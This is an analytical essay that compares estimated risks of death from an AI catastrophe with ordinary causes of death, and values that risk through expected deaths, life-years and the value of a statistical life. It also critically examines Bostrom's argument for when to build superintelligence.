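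Even a low probability of death from AI would make it the leading cause of death for a young American child, because few children that age die from anything else. Only about one five-year-old in 700 dies before 15. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% per decade, which is within the range for the leading cause of death at age five. Many superforecasters probably expect the danger to come later in the century, which would lower the figure for the next ten years. Still, someone who considers AI a remote threat to humanity could consistently rank it among the main threats to a small child.

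A smaller risk of death from AI catastrophe is enough to exceed the risk from a less common cause. The CDC, the US public health agency, counted 7,749 suicides among Americans aged 55 to 64 in 2024, about 2.2% of deaths at those ages. That implies that a 55-year-old has about a 0.18% risk of dying by suicide within ten years, compared with an 8.2% risk of dying from any cause.

### How the break-even risk varies between people

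At 30, an American man's chance of dying within ten years is 2.2% and a woman's is 1.1%, so the AI risk that would equal all other causes of death is twice as high for men as for women. The gaps between ethnic groups are wider, with a ten-year risk at 30 of 0.5% for Asian Americans and 5.2% for American Indians and Alaska Natives. A 2% AI risk over the same ten years would be nearly four times the ordinary risk for the first group and less than half of it for the second.

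At American death rates from 2024, about 8.6% of 23-year-old men would die before age 54, compared with 5.6% at British rates from 2021–2023. The 3.7% AI risk from the 2022 calculation would therefore make up 40% of a British man's combined risk and 30% of an American man's.

Ordinary death rates are higher in most low-income countries, so the AI risk that would equal them is higher there too. If 1.4% of a country's five-year-olds died before turning 15, ten times the American proportion, a 1% AI risk would be smaller than a child's risk from all other causes combined, though probably still larger than the risk from any single one.

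Break-even risks also change from year to year. Xu and colleagues report that the American death rate fell by 15.9% between 2023 and 2024 for people aged 25 to 34, but by only 2.0% for those aged 65 to 74. Accidental deaths fell sharply. Provisional CDC figures for 2025 show that the overall age-adjusted rate fell a further 4.6%, with declines in every age group. AI could therefore move up the ranking for young adults even if its danger stayed the same.

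### The break-even risk over a lifetime

Everyone dies of something, so over a whole lifetime, deaths from AI replace deaths from other causes. If AI killed 182 of 1,000 people and heart disease kept its present share of the other 818 deaths, heart disease would also kill 182. AI is therefore the most likely cause of death only for someone whose lifetime risk of dying from AI exceeds about 18%.

The next table applies the same method to other causes. It uses each cause's share of American deaths in 2024 as a rough stand-in for a person's lifetime risk.

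| Ordinary cause | Share of US deaths, 2024 | Lifetime AI risk that equals it |
|---|---|---|
| All causes together | 100% | 50% |
| Heart disease and stroke | 27.6% | 21.6% |
| Heart disease | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Cancer | 20.2% | 16.8% |
| Accidents | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Suicide | 1.6% | 1.6% |

If heart disease and stroke are counted as one cause, the risk of death from AI would have to be more than three percentage points higher to rank first. Official statisticians also choose how to group causes, and the CDC (2025), for example, does not rank lung cancer or motor vehicle accidents as separate causes. It cautions that a cause can fall in the ranking while its death rate stays the same.

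The 18% threshold applies at every age, but an old person may die before AGI arrives. For someone with a 50% chance of living to see AGI, the lifetime risk reaches 18% if AGI, once it arrives, has a 36% chance of killing them. The table below gives this required chance (c × d in the risk formula) for British men of each age, using the earlier probabilities that they live to see AGI.

| Age in 2026 | Required c × d, median arrival 2030 | Required c × d, median arrival 2050 |
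|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 23% |
| 50 | 19% | 32% |
| 80 | 28% | 91% |

### Testing Christiano's sentence

Christiano said that for most people in the room, an AI accident is the most likely reason they will die. Press accounts changed the risk or the timing implied by this claim. A heading in Digi24's Romanian report, *Avertismentul unui membru al conducerii OpenAI*, says AI "will probably" be the cause of death for most of the audience. That would require a lifetime risk above 50%, whereas Christiano's actual claim requires only 18%. The report later translates his sentence correctly and notes that it is a personal assessment, not based on a mortality study. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* says AI will become deadlier than heart disease, cancer and accidental injuries "very soon", which turns a remark about how people will eventually die into a forecast about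 the next few years.

Read literally, as a claim about whole lives, the sentence is true on some of Christiano's numbers and false on others. In 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, that is just high enough to make the sentence true for a listener aged 20 or 50, but too low for one aged 80. If the median is 2050, it is too low at every age in the table. His 2023 figure for deaths from a takeover alone was 11%, which is too low at any age.

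His estimates since then are higher. He described a 50% chance of a takeover in the next three years if developers take the fastest path. If a takeover kills half of people, as his 2023 figures implied, that gives a listener a 25% risk of death, and the sentence is true for most people who would otherwise live through those three years. His overall September estimate, a 15% chance of losing control within three years, gives a 7.5% risk of death. For the sentence to be true on that estimate, the chance of a takeover during a listener's whole life would have to be about 36%. That requires about a 25% chance of a later takeover if none happens in the first three years, which someone who expects superintelligence soon could easily believe.

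Few other published estimates are high enough to support the literal reading. The 7.9% used in the 2022 calculation is less than half the probability required. The mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 16.2%, is too low even if every catastrophe they had in mind killed everyone. Only the upper end of Hinton's 10–20% range is high enough.

The claim is much easier to defend over ten years, at least on Christiano's numbers. A 7.5% risk is higher than the risk of dying from all ordinary causes combined for anyone under about 53, and higher than the risk of dying from heart disease for anyone under about 73, if heart disease accounts for its usual 22% of deaths. These ages would be higher if the calculation included the risk of a takeover after the third year, and lower if many of the deaths came long after a takeover.

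On more moderate estimates, the ten-year claim holds mainly for the young. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or roughly 0.4% per decade. That is nearly three times the ordinary risk of death for a five-year-old, and within the range for the leading cause of death for a 30-year-old. For listeners aged 50 or 75, heart disease and cancer would still be much more likely causes of death. Most of the audience were presumably adults, so whether the claim was true of "most people in this room" depends on their ages and on whose estimate one accepts.

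### Fifteen times likelier than a car crash

Christiano's ranking of catastrophe above everyday dangers had a precedent in *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, a 2021 book by Andrew Leigh, an Australian member of parliament. According to its blurb, a typical American has a one in six chance of dying in a catastrophe such as nuclear war, bioterrorism or out-of-control AI, which is 15 times the risk of dying in a car crash and 31 times the risk of being murdered.

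The one-in-six figure almost certainly comes from *The Precipice* (2020), where Toby Ord gives it as the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century. The blurb appears to treat this figure as a personal risk of death without converting it. Dividing one in six by fifteen gives 1.1%, or one in 90, which is a plausible lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. The comparison is therefore between a century of catastrophe risk and a lifetime of car-crash risk.

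Correcting the time period changes the ratio only a little. If the risk of existential catastrophe is the same every year, one in six per century is about 0.18% a year. An American newborn, who can expect to live 79 years, then has a 13% chance of being alive when a catastrophe happens, compared with 8.8% for a 30-year-old and 2.3% for a 75-year-old. Older people are also less likely to die in a car crash in their remaining years, because they have fewer of them. If the yearly risk of a fatal crash is also constant, catastrophe remains about twelve times as likely as a fatal crash at every age.

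Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe includes futures that people survive. If a given person has only a 50% chance of dying in one, the ratio falls to about six. But his estimate leaves out disasters from which humanity would recover, such as a nuclear war that killed a billion people, and including them would raise the ratio. The blurb's claim is therefore stronger than the arithmetic supports, but on Ord's estimate an American is still several times as likely to die in a catastrophe as in a car crash.

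This result depends on Ord's total of one in six. AI is only part of that total, and he gave pandemics alone one chance in 30, a fifth of it. Ord hasn't abandoned his general outlook. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* that in a recent post he judged the climate risk to have fallen and the nuclear risk to have risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. But Vasco Grilo's guess for extinction from any cause, one in a million over ten years, reverses the comparison. It makes a car crash about 1,400 times as likely as human extinction to kill an American.

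### Parents and children

People who compare AI with heart disease usually have one person's death in mind. Ordinary causes mostly kill family members at different times, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once.

For a mother and father, both 30, with five-year-old twins, the chance that at least one of the four dies within ten years is 3.5% at 2024 American death rates. If the deaths were unrelated, the chance that all four die would be about one in two billion. The true chance is higher, because a family can die together in a car crash or a house fire, but it is still tiny. A 3.5% risk of extinction over the same ten years would give the family the same chance of losing someone, but about four times as many expected deaths, because all four would die.

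One of the twins has a 2.0% risk of dying from ordinary causes between the ages of five and 35. With the inputs of the 2022 calculation, AI is nearly twice as likely as all other causes combined to kill the child in that period. If a catastrophe killed only half of all people, the two risks would be about equal. The parents' ordinary risks are higher, so a parent may have more reason to worry about AI for the child's sake than for their own.

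However, a child's risk of dying differs from a parent's risk of being bereaved. A parent of 30 has roughly an 11% chance of outliving a given five-year-old child, assuming that their deaths are independent and death rates stay at 2024 levels. About two-thirds of that chance comes from cases in which the child dies after 45, when the parent is over 70. The risk of extinction slightly lowers the 11%, because extinction would leave no surviving parents and would prevent some later bereavements.

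A disaster that killed half of humanity would bereave far more parents than extinction would. If each person's survival were independent, the twins' mother would have a 37.5% chance of surviving and losing at least one child. A 1% chance of such a disaster within ten years would therefore give her a 0.375% risk of that outcome, higher than the 0.29% chance that ordinary causes kill either twin in the same period. Families share homes, water and hospitals, so their members would probably tend to survive or die together, which would reduce the number of bereaved parents.

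One reader of the 2022 calculation asked what someone should do if they learned for certain that they would die exactly ten years from now. The reader's answer was to tell everyone, because the news would also be evidence that humanity was about to go extinct. This reasoning works surprisingly well for a 30-year-old. Ordinary causes kill about 0.21% of Americans aged 35 to 44 each year, so if the extinction risk in that future year were also 0.21%, there would be an even chance that their children and friends would die with them. For an 85-year-old, the news would be very weak evidence of extinction, because an ordinary death at 95 is likely anyway.

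### Counted deaths and forecast deaths on one chart

Another reader suggested ranking existential risks beside medical ones on an infographic for American students. The reader estimated that a college-aged American has about a one in 6,000 chance each year of dying in a vehicle accident, and the same chance of dying by suicide. If AGI would have a 10% chance of killing them when it arrived, it is a greater risk than either cause if its chance of arriving in the coming year is above one in 600. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2045 would find it hard to put next year's chance that low. The reader worried, though, that the infographic would look preachy or strange to people who rejected the forecasts.

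Such a chart would also be open to an objection readers made to the 2022 comparison, that viewers may trust a guess as much as a count of deaths. The objection applies most strongly to a chart of yearly risks, because the risk in a single year is the hardest to forecast.

Deaths from ordinary causes can be counted and deaths from a future AI catastrophe can't, but past counts can also mislead about the future. A chart of causes of death made in 2019 wouldn't have included COVID-19, which was still the tenth leading cause of death in the United States in 2023. It fell to fifteenth in 2024, when it killed 31,426 people. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war also has to compare a danger that can't be measured by counting deaths with others that can.

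A break-even table partly answers the objection because it needs no forecast of AI. Its main column is based on recorded deaths, which readers can compare with their own estimate of the AI risk. The table also shows the ages at which uncertainty about that risk changes the answer. If the ten-year risk of dying from AI is between 0.1% and 10%, it is far below the combined risk from ordinary causes for a 75-year-old, but above it across almost all of that range for a five-year-old. For a 30-year-old, it could be anything from a sixteenth of the ordinary risk to six times as much, so a chart with a single bar for AI would hide the main source of doubt.

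James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, worries instead about how people judge risks. Broad and Metz quote him as saying that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". He says that because people drive more often than they fly, they wrongly think airlines are more dangerous than cars. He expects AI to cause a great deal of concern because it is unfamiliar and seems beyond anyone's control.

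Hammitt's point gives people good reason to distrust their own alarm. It may also mean that they are too relaxed about car crashes and heart disease, which they could do more to avoid. But it describes how people feel about a risk, and cars can be compared with planes because investigators have counted the crashes of both. There is no similar record for AI, so fear of the new could lead people to overestimate the danger, or the lack of any past disaster could lead them to ignore it.

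Sceptics therefore need a separate argument that the risk is low. One comes from Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who told Broad and Metz that AI that could escape and kill millions is very far away, and that a virus doing so is a much greater worry. If he is right, the AI bar on a chart for the next ten years should be very short. For a five-year-old, the ten-year risk of death from AI would still have to be less than about 0.03% to fall clearly below that from the leading ordinary cause.

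## Expected deaths and lost life-years among people now alive

If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. Roughly 62 million people die each year from all causes, so 82 million deaths is about 16 months' worth at the current rate.

### What an expected death is

The expected number of deaths is the number of deaths in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability and added up across all outcomes. Here, a 1% chance of 8.2 billion deaths and a 99% chance of none give 82 million expected deaths. The actual number will be either 8.2 billion or zero, so "expected" does not have its everyday meaning of "likely".

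In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), Richard Posner, an American federal judge who also wrote on economics, supposed that a tsunami like the one that struck the Indian Ocean comes once a century and kills 250,000 people. The expected toll is then 2,500 deaths a year, although in most years nobody dies. Posner argued that the yearly cost of warning systems should be compared with the 2,500, not the 250,000.

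Asteroids are a more extreme case. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book on catastrophes, puts their expected toll at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest strikes.

An epidemic certain to kill 82 million people, chosen at random, would have the same expected death toll as a 1% chance of extinction. Either would give each person a 1% chance of death. But an epidemic leaves survivors, who can learn from it and prepare better for the next one, so a government might have reasons to treat the two differently even though the expected deaths are equal.

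A catastrophe that killed 99% of people alive today would kill about 8.1 billion, and killing the last 1% would add only 82 million deaths. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, trace this comparison to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A percentage reduction in extinction risk can be absolute or relative. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. A relative cut of 0.1%, from 10% to 9.99%, would save about 820,000 lives in expectation.

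Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade implies more than 820 million expected deaths, or 13 years of deaths at the current rate. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 implies 31 million, or six months of deaths at the current rate. Neither figure is adjusted for people who would die of something else first.

### Counting the years people would have lived

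A catastrophe would kill the young as well as the old, so its toll also has to be counted in life-years. Gregory Lewis roughly estimated the total in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He subtracted the world's mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 years lost per person, or 247 billion life-years if all 7.6 billion people died the next day. He called the method very naive.

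Lewis's mean age is too high. In an unchanging population with a life expectancy of 70.5 years, one person in 70.5 would die each year, or 116 million of 8.2 billion people. The real number is little more than half that because the real population is younger, with people born in recent decades greatly outnumbering those born seventy or eighty years ago. The average age in the unchanging population would be about 37, close to Lewis's figure, so the real average must be lower.

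Subtracting someone's age from life expectancy at birth also understates the years they have left. Life expectancy at birth is an average that includes people who die in infancy or middle age, and anyone who reaches 75 has already outlived them. An American newborn can expect to live 79 years, so subtraction would give a 75-year-old four more, but about 62% of Americans aged 75 live at least another ten. Lewis's method gives an 80-year-old minus 9.5 years, so it would count that person's death as a gain in life-years.

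A simple model corrects both problems. In it, people die at ages spread evenly between 45 and 96, which keeps life expectancy at 70.5, and births grow by 1.7% a year. The model population has the same death rate as the real world, and its members have on average 44 years left. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about 360 billion life-years, or an expected loss of 3.6 billion for each percentage point of extinction risk.

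The model leaves out child deaths, and real births haven't grown so steadily, so the 44 could be wrong by a few years. An American calculation based on actual ages gives a similar result. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, two philosophers who work on catastrophic risk, use official life expectancies and a projection of the American population by age. They estimate that a catastrophe that killed every American in 2033 would mean the loss of 14.6 billion life-years. That is also 44 years for each of the 330 million Americans they assume elsewhere in the paper. The average would be slightly lower if the projected population were larger.

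One percentage point of extinction risk is an expected loss of 3.6 billion life-years. If the 62 million people who die in a year lose an average of 20 years each, ordinary deaths take 1.24 billion life-years a year, and one point of extinction risk is equivalent to almost three years of them. Measured in deaths, it is equivalent to 16 months. Counting life-years instead of deaths therefore roughly doubles the relative weight of an AI catastrophe, though the exact factor depends on the assumed 20 years. A year of ordinary deaths would take 3.6 billion life-years only if the average loss were 58 years, which would mean the typical person dying was a child or a teenager.

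### How the loss shrinks as people age

These totals apply only if the catastrophe happens now. If it happens later, some people alive today will already have died, and the rest will have fewer years to lose. The table uses the same model and counts only people alive today.

| When the catastrophe happens | People alive today who are still living | Expected deaths per point of risk | Average years lost by each victim | Life-years per point of risk |
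|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.2 billion | 82 million | 44 | 3.6 billion |
| In 5 years | 7.9 billion | 79 million | 40 | 3.2 billion |
| In 25 years | 6.3 billion | 63 million | 28 | 1.8 billion |
| In 50 years | 3.3 billion | 33 million | 16 | 0.5 billion |

People alive today would lose about half as many life-years in a catastrophe 25 years from now as in one tomorrow, and about 15% as many in one 50 years from now. A catastrophe in 50 years would kill nearly all of today's children, but by then they would be in their fifties and sixties.

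When the risk of extinction is spread evenly over a century, it causes far fewer expected deaths among people alive today than the total risk suggests, because many of them will die of other causes first. Suppose, as Lewis did, that the risk is 1% over a century, or 0.01% a year. People alive today have 44 years left on average, so their average chance of dying in the catastrophe is about 0.44%. That makes about 36 million expected deaths, not 82 million. The expected loss in life-years falls even further, from 3.6 billion to about 1 billion, because many of the victims would be old. Spreading the superforecasters' risk evenly over the rest of the century likewise reduces expected deaths from 31 million to about 18 million.

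Lewis's own estimate of the cost of saving a life-year avoids the problem because it covers a single year. He assumed that spending $1 billion would cut that year's extinction risk by about 1% of its level. His model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Using 360 billion life-years instead of 247 billion lowers the mean to about $6,300. The result depends far more on the assumed effect of the $1 billion, which is a guess. If the money were a tenth as effective, the cost would be ten times higher.

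He pointed out that the same spending ten years later would be worth less to someone who cares only about people alive now, which gives that person more reason to deal with near-term risks. In 2018 he also thought the risk was probably lower then than it would be later in the century, which would reduce the loss further. People who now expect superintelligence within a few years believe the reverse, so the first two rows of the table matter most to them.

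Some people who hold a person-affecting view would not discount later deaths in this way, and would count anyone who exists when the catastrophe happens, whoever they turn out to be. On that view, hiding a bomb with a thousand-year timer still harms its victims. Counting the future population instead of today's would then restore most of the loss, although Lewis expected the world's population to grow older, which would reduce the years lost per person.

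Over a decade, excluding people not yet born makes a modest difference to the count of lost life-years. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025.

### Putting a price on the risk

Governments weigh the benefits of safety measures against their costs by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 a year in pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying at work that year. Together they would give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

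Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life either by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death or by observing what they do. For example, they look at how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs, or how much customers spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a main value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

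#### Posner's $600 trillion

Posner applied this method to human extinction in his 2004 book, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He considered asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and an accident in a particle accelerator. Parson notes that Posner set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress.

Posner accepted that studies of workers gave values of several million dollars per life, but he didn't multiply that figure by the six billion people then living. One reason, according to The Harvard Crimson, was that people in poorer countries accept greater risks for higher pay. The other was his belief that people care disproportionately little about remote dangers. For a risk of death below one in a million, he cut the value of a life to $50,000. Six billion lives at that value come to $300 trillion, which he doubled to $600 trillion as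 a crude allowance for future generations.

Posner then worked backwards from government spending to the probability it implied. The United States spent about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Divided by $600 trillion, that implies a probability of about 1 in 150 million a year, not far from estimates of how often an asteroid large enough to kill nearly everyone strikes. For an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner put the yearly chance at 1 in 250,000. This was above his cut-off, so he used $2 million per life, for a total loss of $3 quadrillion. He concluded that the government was spending far too little.

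Posner valued the death of a quarter of humanity at five times the death of everyone only because the smaller asteroid strikes more often.

The result of the accelerator calculation depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Posner estimated the benefits of a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, and the expected loss from a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of destroying the Earth at $500 million, for a net loss of $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about a similar fear over a European collider, changes the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million, which produces a net gain of $1.1 billion. Using $5 million per life instead raises the cost of extinction to $30 quadrillion, which would make the collider look like a terrible idea.

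The cut-off matters less for AI because most published estimates are far above one in a million a year. Grilo's guess of one in a million over ten years is below the cut-off, so Posner's method would divide the resulting expected loss by as much as a hundred.

#### Shulman and Thornley's package

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should spend more on preventing catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these imply a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. Because such a catastrophe might kill only five in every nine people, the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%.

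They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used, they are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that all the benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, which is still more than the cost.

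These assumptions about the value of a life and the timing are cautious. With $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. None of the calculations include lives saved in other countries.

The reduction in risk is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may be true, but it is a judgement. The calculation also doesn't show that spending on AI safety would pass the test on its own, since AI accounts for only up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in listed costs, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics.

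The case is closer when valuing life-years instead of lives. At $100,000 per life-year, they put the benefit at $412 billion. If about 80% of that goes to people already alive, the benefit to them is about $330 billion, which is less than the $400 billion ceiling and barely more than the itemised costs. With the preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, the package would again pass easily.

#### Jones's share of national income

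In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones multiplies a 1% risk of death from AI by a $10 million value of life and gets $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this amount would justify spending 5–10% of income each year if the spending eliminated the whole risk.

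In the main case of his full model, there is a single 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The model places no value on future generations, and it accounts for ageing. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the danger arrives, so the value of that person's life falls from $10 million to $7.5 million.

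In Jones's model, optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million runs with varying assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in about a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with his own starting point, which valued removing the entire risk at $100,000. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per American and remove only a third of the risk. In the March 2025 version, the model appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. If all ten years of lost consumption count, spending a year's output reduces the risk by 0.25 points, which is worth about 30% of a year's consumption, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. The same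 equation gives 15.8% if the risk is 10% instead of 1%.

Jones's average of 8.1% has the same problem, so it is too high for the risks of up to 2% that he considered. This does not affect the simpler point that a person who values small risks as American regulators do would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. Whether spending less than that is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, which Jones had to assume.

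In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the risk is as low as LeCun suggests, about 1%. People alive today should be willing to give up less, because they have an average of 44 years left, while the planner looks ahead forever.

### Whether prices for tiny risks hold for large ones

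Estimates of the value of a statistical life are based on risks of about 1 in 10,000. Parson cites work by Ronald Howard showing that the price per unit of risk should be roughly constant below about 1 in 1,000 and change above it. Most of the AI risks that worry researchers are larger than 1 in 1,000.

The amount people will pay to remove a risk does not keep rising in proportion to the risk, because they run out of money. At $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth $10,000, a 10% risk $1 million, and a 50% risk $5 million. An American who earns $85,000 a year for 40 years earns only $3.4 million in total, so could not pay the last amount. Well before that point, each further payment would mean giving up something more important, such as a home. Jones finds the same effect in his model. A shortcut that ignores it gives spending of 10% of output for a 0.5% risk, close to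 the model's 8.3%, but 40% for a 1% risk, compared with the model's 15.8%.

The amount people would demand to accept a risk is very different from the amount they would pay to avoid it. *The Black Hole Case* recounts Posner's view that someone offered money to face a one-in-two chance of death might well demand an infinite amount. So for a large risk, multiplying the risk by $10 million can give a figure far above what people could pay to avoid it and far below what they would accept to face it.

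This difference matters for AI because the people at risk didn't choose to be. If they have a right not to be put at risk, the relevant figure is the compensation they would demand, which for a 10% chance of death might be more than anyone could offer. If they must pay AI companies or governments to reduce the danger, the figure is limited by their income. Cost-benefit analysis usually uses the second figure, which tends to make the harm look smaller.

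Small changes to a large risk are easier to value. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower an American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, or 1 in 18,000 a year, which is within the range that studies of workers cover. Ordinary values for mortality risk could also work for a safety measure that reduced AI risk from 10% to 9.9%, but not for a decision about whether to build superintelligence at all, if building it means accepting the whole 10%.

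*The Black Hole Case* objects to any adjustment, arguing that "dead is dead" and that the value of a life can't depend on how likely it was to end. On its view, people who price a life differently at different levels of risk are being irrational, and the calculation shouldn't copy their mistake. This is a strong objection to Posner's hundredfold cut. Parson finds no evidence for the cut, partly because a one-in-a-million risk to a life valued at $5 million justifies only $5 of precaution, too little to observe in wages. The objection is weaker for large risks, because a person who won't pay ten times as much to avoid a 50% risk as a 5% risk may not have the money.

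Dollar totals also give more weight to the rich. If each of 8.2 billion lives is valued at $10 million, a figure based on what Americans pay for safety, one percentage point of extinction risk would cost $820 trillion. Using each country's own figure would give a much smaller total, but only by treating an early death in a poor country as a smaller loss. Counting deaths or life-years avoids this, since a death or a year of life counts the same wherever someone lives.

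## The lives that advanced AI might save

Counts of expected deaths usually assume that anyone whom AI doesn't kill will die at about the usual age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) challenges that assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Without such an advance, nearly everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

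Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient tomorrow, but without it her heart will probably kill her within months. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that some writers make, because a player who refuses to pull the trigger goes home unharmed.

This premise also affects how AI ranks among causes of death. If heart disease death rates stay as they are now, AI becomes a more likely lifetime cause of death than heart disease once the risk from AI exceeds about 18%. If a successful AI cured heart disease within ten years, a 30-year-old's chance of dying of heart disease would be well below 1%, so even a 1% risk from AI would be higher. AI could then be more likely than heart disease to kill a 30-year-old and still raise their life expectancy.

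### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life and never launching gives 40, so launching is better if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for success improving the quality of life. If it added 20 years and made every year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

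Here x is a risk of death, so it corresponds to c × d in the formula for one person's risk. Bostrom adds that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%, because such an AI might not kill everyone. A probability of 100% would be tolerable only if the survivors also got very long lives. If a takeover were certain, killed half of humanity and left everyone else with their ordinary 40 remaining years, launching would cut the average remaining life from 40 years to 20.

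### What the 97% depends on

The 97% limit is based on weighting a year of life in the year 3000 the same as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, even their own, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At an annual rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one now.

Discounting future years has the same effect on the sum as a higher death rate. Bostrom's 40 years correspond to a constant risk of death of 2.5% a year, so at a 3% discount rate they are worth 1/0.055, or 18.2 years. The 1,400 years are worth 1/0.0307, or 32.6 years. The limit is therefore 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. Discount rates of 1.5% and 5%, which Bostrom also uses, give limits of 61% and 32%.

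He also assumes that death rates fall on the day of the launch. Yet he doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then worldwide distribution. Superintelligence might shorten those steps, but it would still have to make the treatments and distribute them. If the treatments arrived 20 years after the launch, the undiscounted limit would fall only to 95%, but the limit with a 3% discount would fall to 21%.

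The 1,400-year life expectancy also depends on more than a thousand years without a major war or another AI disaster. A further 1% annual risk of death after a successful launch would cut it to 93 years.

Extra years may also become less valuable as a life gets longer. Bostrom models this by raising the number of years to the power 0.74, a typical figure in studies of how people value length of life. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. Those studies asked about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether the same exponent holds for a thousand years.

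Some outcomes may be worse than death. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another reader thought Bostrom had deliberately left out such fates, along with other "arcane" matters such as aliens and simulated worlds. But medicine that could keep people healthy for centuries could also prolong their suffering, so it is hard to count on that benefit while dismissing the suffering as too exotic.

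The table shows how each change affects the limit.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking, now or never |
|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
| Later years worth less (power 0.74) | 93% |
| 3% discount, and life after success twice as good | 72% |
| Extra 1% yearly risk of death after success | 57% |
| Failure brings 1,400 years as bad as success would be good | 49% |
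| 3% discount | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 33% |
| 3% discount, and treatments arrive 20 years after launch | 21% |

Even the lowest limit is higher than most published estimates of the risk. If the only alternative were never to build superintelligence, people who care only about their own remaining years could rationally accept a risk that would horrify them in other settings.

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, models a planner who decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much larger total risk.

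Longer lives could justify a greater risk of AI catastrophe than economic growth could, because a catastrophe takes away years of life and longer lives add them, whereas money makes each year only somewhat better. Suppose growth makes every year of a person's life 20% better. Someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 17% to get it. If AI also doubled the number of years left, the limit would be 58%.

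### Waiting while safety improves

The real choice also includes launching later, when the technology may be safer. Bostrom therefore also assumes that safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fixed fraction every year.

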